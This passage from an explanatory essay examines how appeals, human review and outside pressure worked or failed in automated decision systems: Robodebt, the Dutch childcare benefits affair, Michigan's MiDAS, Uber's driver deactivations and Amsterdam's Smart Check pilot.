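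But four bodies are far too few to establish this. Four features that a board either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations don't appear in the table. Access may also not be what causes change, because an organisation that is willing to change is more likely to let outsiders see its systems and might have changed anyway. And people are more likely to write about boards that publicly succeeded or failed than about those that met twice a year and changed nothing.

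Comparing recommendations to the same company avoids some of these problems, since the board, its powers and its funding stay the same. Shiffman and colleagues sorted the board's recommendations by type in December 2023. Of those with proof of full or partial implementation, 51% concerned the wording of Meta's policies and 29% concerned enforcement, which includes software, human review and appeals. Of those still in progress, 28% concerned wording and 47% concerned enforcement. Meta therefore seems to change its written rules more readily than the systems that apply them. Part of the difference may be that the board can confirm a rule change by reading the new rule, but needs Meta to show how its reviewers and software apply it.

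## Four cases in which safeguards failed or came late

West Midlands Police dropped its violence prediction system before using it on anyone. In the Australian, Dutch, Michigan and Uber cases, the faults became widely known only after people had lost money or work. All four cases had appeals, human reviewers or both, at least officially.

### Robodebt: people won, and the scheme went on

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records mostly show earnings for the whole year. From July 2016, an automated scheme later known as Robodebt spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported while on benefits, the scheme treated the difference as a likely debt.

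Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her average for the year is 1,000 dollars. If the benefit falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above 250, the scheme concludes that it overpaid her by 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in total. She owes nothing. In general, if B(y) is the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight, the averaged debt is

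Σ [B(yᵢ) − B(ȳ)],

where yᵢ is what she really earned in each fortnight on benefits and ȳ is her average. The method reliably gives the right answer only if her income never changes, and few people who move in and out of work have such an income.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the scheme sent about that many notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be several years old, and if they didn't reply, the scheme used their averaged income.

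A recipient could ask the department to review the debt, then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. He made five such rulings that year. The appellants had effective control over their own debts, but the scheme continued for 32 months after the March ruling.

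The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) helps explain why. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't cite them. The department carried out each ruling for the person concerned and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, and a loss there would have been much harder to ignore. The department also had no effective system for spotting rulings that affected more than one person.

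The government's own lawyers had also advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in 2017, officials gave a misleading account of that advice.

Legal aid lawyers eventually took the question to the Federal Court. Their first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Their second client, Deanna Amato, had learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. In November 2019, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

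By then the government had claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected 751 million, as Justice Bernard Murphy found when he approved a class action settlement in 2021. It refunded the money and paid another 112 million under that settlement. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further 475 million. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the same reform revived a council that monitors the whole appeals system for problems.

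### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: the courts agreed with the officials

Dutch parents could appeal, but for years they mostly lost. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed them if parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the cost. For example, if childcare cost 10,000 euros and the benefit covered 8,500, a mother had to pay the remaining 1,500. If she could prove she had paid only 1,300, the authority demanded the whole 8,500 back.

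From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used nationality as a risk factor. A staff member examined the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored so high. This reviewer could demand more documents from the parent but had no good way to judge whether a high score was justified.

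The model was only part of the affair. Fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies at once and stopped payments to their customers, often without evidence against the individual parents. The repayment rule came from how the authority and the courts read the law, and it would have been just as harsh if officials had picked every file by hand. A better algorithm alone would have spared some parents a check, but it would not have protected those found to be 200 euros short.

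Parents could file an objection with the authority, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Officials were slow to decide objections, and some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The Council of State held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment, so a judge who believed everything the mother said could still rule against her because of the missing 200 euros.

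The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the authority did not pay it at the time. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated from 2018, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. In October 2019, the Council of State changed its reading of the same law and let the authority set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid. Under that reading, the mother in the example would keep 98% of her 8,500 euros and repay 170.

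A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that ministers, officials, parliament and judges had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

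Each recognised victim is entitled to at least 30,000 euros. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them, though many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. Successive governments have promised to pay childcare providers directly, which would end the repayment demands, but they have postponed the change.

### MiDAS: notices that people never saw

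Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and it could spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter. When the figures conflicted, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within ten days, or whose answers the system counted as an admission, could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

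The agency often sent these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, so someone accused of wrongly receiving 1,000 dollars could owe 5,000 plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and those who first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund had usually missed the deadline.

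The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results:

| | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Removing the human may explain only part of the 41-point gap, because the two groups of cases probably also differed in whether the agency had heard from the claimant. A claimant who never saw the questionnaire was likely to get an automatic finding, while one who replied in detail was more likely to reach a member of staff. Human review also offered poor protection, since 44% of the fraud findings made with it were still wrong.

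The agency demanded almost $20,000 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund, although he had protested. It then admitted its mistake and repaid him. The repayment solved only his own immediate problem, so he sued on behalf of other claimants as well.

The United Auto Workers union and several claimants had already sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, and a 2017 settlement of the union's case required human review. The state refunded about 21 million dollars, and lawmakers cut the penalties. Michigan argued that people could not claim damages under the state's constitution, and its supreme court did not reject that argument until July 2022, nearly seven years after Bauserman sued. The state then agreed to pay 20 million dollars in compensation. It also hired the consultancy Deloitte that year to build a replacement for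 MiDAS.

### Uber: two reviewers who could not be shown to matter

On paper, Uber's drivers had the strongest human review in any of these cases. Software looked for signs of fraud, and a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber told the court that two members of this team had to agree before Uber closed an account. Under internal protocols, they also had to consider facts beyond the software's output.

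Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud challenged this description. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that each had received a message saying the decision was final, and that only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. In March 2021, the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account of its procedure and ruled that humans had been meaningfully involved.

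Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But it could not explain how they had influenced the outcome, and according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were no examples of the team talking to a driver after a first warning and then deciding. In April 2023, the court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. It ruled that three of the four account closures were solely automated and broke Article 22 of the GDPR.

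The two courts heard about much the same procedure but reached opposite results because the second expected Uber to prove that the procedure worked. Placing the burden of proof on Uber helps drivers, because only the company holds the evidence of what its reviewers did.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. The court also rejected the driver's demand for an explanation of the automated part, so this driver ended up with less information than those Uber had not spoken to.

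For the other three, the court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decision and their general weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. According to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the court thought secrecy might justify withholding some details but not all of them. Metikoš regrets that the court applied the right to this information only to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human formally decides. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 without requiring full automation.

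In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, the information it had been ordered to provide. Uber had sent them only further details of the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case. The penalty, which the judge refused to cap, was 4,000 euros a day and had reached 584,000 euros after 146 days.

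Uber played down the reach of the 2023 rulings, telling TaxiPoint, a trade publication, that they concerned only "a few specific drivers from the UK" and very specific circumstances. In a separate case in 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers after the company failed to appear. Uber told Computer Weekly, in *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, that it had not known about the case and would contest the judgment.

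A much larger group of drivers, more than 170, complained instead to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, through the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. CNIL dates the complaint to 2020, but PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, gives 2019 in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

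The first result was a 10 million euro fine in December 2023, imposed on Uber for obstructing drivers' access to information. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) found that Uber had given drivers its guidance on their data only in English. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights* (2024) reported that the company had also made requests for personal data needlessly complicated.

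In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for the deactivations themselves. The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The regulator found no human intervention in these decisions, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

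The appeal court condemned permanent closures for fraud, which staff had supposedly reviewed, while the regulator condemned decisions that, on its findings, nobody had reviewed. An employer could fix the problem the regulator found by adding a reviewer and still have the problem the court found.

Uber disputes the regulator's account. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all suspensions for suspected fraud, so it understates how many people the decision concerns, but it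 suggests that permanent removals for low ratings were rare. PersonalData.IO maintains that drivers received no warning and had no chance to appeal.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed. It is also still contesting the 10 million euro fine and a 290 million euro fine for sending drivers' data to the United States. The drivers do not receive the fine, but PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Sterling that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

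TaxiPoint's *Uber fined nearly €825million over automated driver account blocking* reports that the offending systems ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has since stopped the practices. If those dates are right, the practices had ended before the appeal court ruled and long before the regulator imposed its fine. The drivers' complaints and the investigation may have persuaded Uber to stop, but nothing Uber has published shows whether they did.

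### Who could make the system change

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | July 2016 to November 2019 | Fraud model from 2013, strict repayment rule until October 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Human role | Staff no longer checked most debts | Staff checked high scores without knowing the reasons | None in most fraud findings | Symbolic in three closures, absent in others |
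| Individual challenges | Some won, for themselves only | Mostly lost until 2019 | Some won, for themselves only | Three drivers won an order for information |
| Outside pressure | Legal aid lawyers and the Federal Court | Journalists and members of parliament | A union, claimants and the courts | A union, campaign groups, a court and a regulator |
| Money for those affected | Refunds and two settlements | At least 30,000 euros each | Refunds and a settlement | Penalties for two drivers, class action in preparation |

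In Australia and Michigan, people proved that the system had wronged them, and the organisations corrected their files but kept treating others the same way. Repaying one determined claimant can suit an organisation, because it costs little and removes the person with the best reason to bring a test case. The Australian government dropped Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the legality of more than a billion dollars of other debts undecided.

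An overturn rate would not have revealed this failure, because it excludes everyone who did not appeal. One remedy would be to require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal in public or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. The Australian agency would have had to make that choice in March 2017.

The Dutch parents had independent judges, and the higher court's rulings applied to everyone, but those rulings were harsh. An appeal can't protect people from a rule that the appeal court endorses. Journalists and politicians could attack the rule directly, which may be why they mattered more in this case than in the others. The court changed its mind after a year of press coverage, though the timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the change.

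The outsiders who helped could all see more than one case. A legal aid office sees dozens of identical debt letters, and a union hears from drivers in several countries. A person who gets one letter is likely to assume they made the mistake. Ofqual withdrew its algorithm's grades within four days in August 2020, perhaps because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them at once. Robodebt's notices, by contrast, arrived in separate homes over three years.

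In a survey by the Dutch regulator, cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in an automated decision. Better notices would help them, but the four cases give little reason to think that notices would be enough. Uber's drivers knew they had lost their accounts, and the Dutch parents knew how much money the state demanded back.

Ending the practice did not repair the harm either. Michigan stopped its automated findings after less than two years, the shortest period of the four, but did not agree to pay damages until seven years later. Drivers lost their income from Uber on the day it blocked them, and claimants lost their tax refunds before anyone heard their side. A rule that suspended the penalty during an appeal would have shifted some of the burden of delay to the organisation. Such a rule would work better for a disputed debt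 than for a driver whom passengers have accused of something dangerous.

### A system that Amsterdam stopped

These cases became famous because their safeguards failed, so they can't show how often safeguards fail. Suppose 100 agencies have an appeal tribunal, 95 of them change a faulty rule the first time they lose, and only the other five become the subject of public inquiries. Someone who read only the inquiries would see all five tribunals fail and might conclude that tribunals are useless. Such cases can establish that a particular failure is possible, such as a department losing five times on the same point and carrying on.

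These four cases are also unusually well documented, partly because the harm was large enough to bring in judges, reporters and parliaments. Smaller systems may fail in other ways that leave fewer records.

Amsterdam did better with Smart Check, an algorithm the city developed to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun report in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that an early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers adjusted the training data, and the bias largely went away in their tests. The city then piloted the system on real applications in 2023.

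In the pilot, Smart Check was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The responsible member of the city's executive ended the project that November.

A council that represents welfare recipients opposed Smart Check before the pilot, but the city went ahead. The pilot's results later changed the city's decision. The council's members had objected to treating applicants as suspects, an objection that adjusting the data could not have resolved, and they might have lost the argument if the algorithm had performed well. But the city had compared the system with its existing staff, had examined who was affected by its mistakes, and had not yet dismissed the people who did the work. Michigan and Australia learned how often their systems were wrong only after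 they had billed people.
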